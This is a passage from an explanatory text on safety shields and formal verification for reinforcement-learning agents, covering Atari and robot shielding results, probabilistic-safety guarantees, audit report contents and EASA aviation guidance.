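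Giacobbe and colleagues shielded two agents, one trained with DQN and the other with IQN, using H = 5, and ran each from the same 30 starts as before. Both then fully satisfied the "shallow" properties (those for which a safe strategy still exists at most ten frames before the violation), such as not overheating the gun in Assault. The shield needed no retraining, and rewards rose only slightly on average. However, 26 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN still failed in every run, so the paper's conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents across all games is too strong.

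The number of action sequences the shield may have to check grows exponentially with H. An Atari agent has up to 18 actions, so there can be about 1.9 million sequences of five actions and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually checks far fewer, because the agent's own choices are safe in most states, but large values of H are still impractical.

A short look-ahead can't help when the mistake comes long before the failure. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, and by the time the miss falls within a five-step look-ahead, no action can prevent it. A car that needs eight steps to stop has the same problem. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) requires every plan to end in a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, that leads to a set of states where the backup keeps the robot safe from then on. Because this set is an invariant, the protection continues beyond the look-ahead as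 long as the model's error margins hold. The method extends the original plan one stage at a time and keeps the longest part from which the backup still works.

### Shields that learn their model

The Atari shield uses a perfect simulator of its environment, which a robot on a street does not have. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model. At each step, the program simulates 512 possible futures, using learned estimates of penalties for later violations to look 30 steps ahead. If at least 99% of these futures look safe, the agent takes its proposed action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

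| | Violations, unshielded | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

These are totals over training, and thousands of violations still interrupted it. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences, especially in the scores.

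*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a newer method from the same researchers, has a firmer theoretical basis. It allows an action only if switching to the backup policy immediately afterwards would keep the risk of ever failing below a small allowance for that step. The allowances add up to the total risk that the user accepts. When the transition probabilities are known, this guarantees that the risk stays within that limit from the start of training. In four small tasks with limits of 1% to 5%, the measured failure rates met the limit or exceeded it by no more than sampling error.

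When the program has to learn the probabilities, the guarantee requires a huge amount of data. The number of visits needed to every combination of state and action grows as

(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the look-ahead, ε the tolerated error, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With H = 10, ε = 0.01, 1,000 states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, that is about 12 billion visits per combination, before constant factors. The experiments needed far less, but the guarantee doesn't explain why. On Seaquest, a version with a neural world model earned more than its predecessor and had a low violation rate. Its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate.

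A shield that allows some risk also has to block some safe behaviour. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a bad action that always leads to failure, and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit. But the shield observes only the room the agent is in. If it allows the bad action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both always fails. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. They also show that a common type of shield, which blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set factor, doesn't guarantee the overall limit.

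A shield can also block too much. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot four fallbacks to try in order: stop, reverse to an earlier state, plan again, and call a human operator. It requires developers to report how often the robot uses each one, along with the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. The auditor should also repeat the search with the shield included.

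### What an audit report must state

"Verified" on its own tells an operator almost nothing. The next table shows what a report on the repaired small controller could contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | the two-neuron network that starts correcting at 0.8, with a fingerprint of its weight file; the same file runs on the machine |
| Model | disturbances of at most 0.5 per step, with the measurements behind that limit; exact sensor readings |
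| Starting states | x = 0 only |
| Property | x stays below 1.4, in words and as a formula |
| Method and bound | induction with k = 1, counting transitions; covers runs of any length |
| Timeouts and unknowns | none |
| Confirmed traces | none for this version; 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 for the previous version, replayed on the machine's software |
| Failure rate | previous version: about 1 in 6,000 three-step runs, if disturbances are uniform |
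| Overrides | none |

For a real policy, the timeout entry should list every unsettled query with its solver and time limit. The report should include the code and traces so that others can re-encode the properties and replay the failures. If the policy uses a shield, the report should give results with and without it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to report rates. For each final policy, it gives both the average reward over 1,000 episodes and a failure probability calculated by a model checker.

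An operator also needs to know why the property matters. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the whole system. For the small controller, that means showing that the machine is safe whenever x is below 1.4. They also want the specifications of learned components to have version numbers and to change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. An audit report also needs a version number and needs to be updated when any of these change.

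### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have started to ask for evidence of this kind. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Applicants must verify a learned component's requirements against a formal specification, give numerical bounds on how well it generalises, and show that it behaves stably across its whole operating domain, including rare and extreme cases. EASA has also released a further draft for consultation, Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the policies discussed here.

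EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods can supply evidence for some of the objectives in the previous issue, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. That network doesn't control anything, so its outputs don't determine its next inputs, and the project didn't have to deal with failures that build up over many steps. A bounded search can supply part of the evidence that a controller meets a formal specification, but an UNSAT verdict for ten steps from a narrow set of starts covers far less than the whole operating domain.
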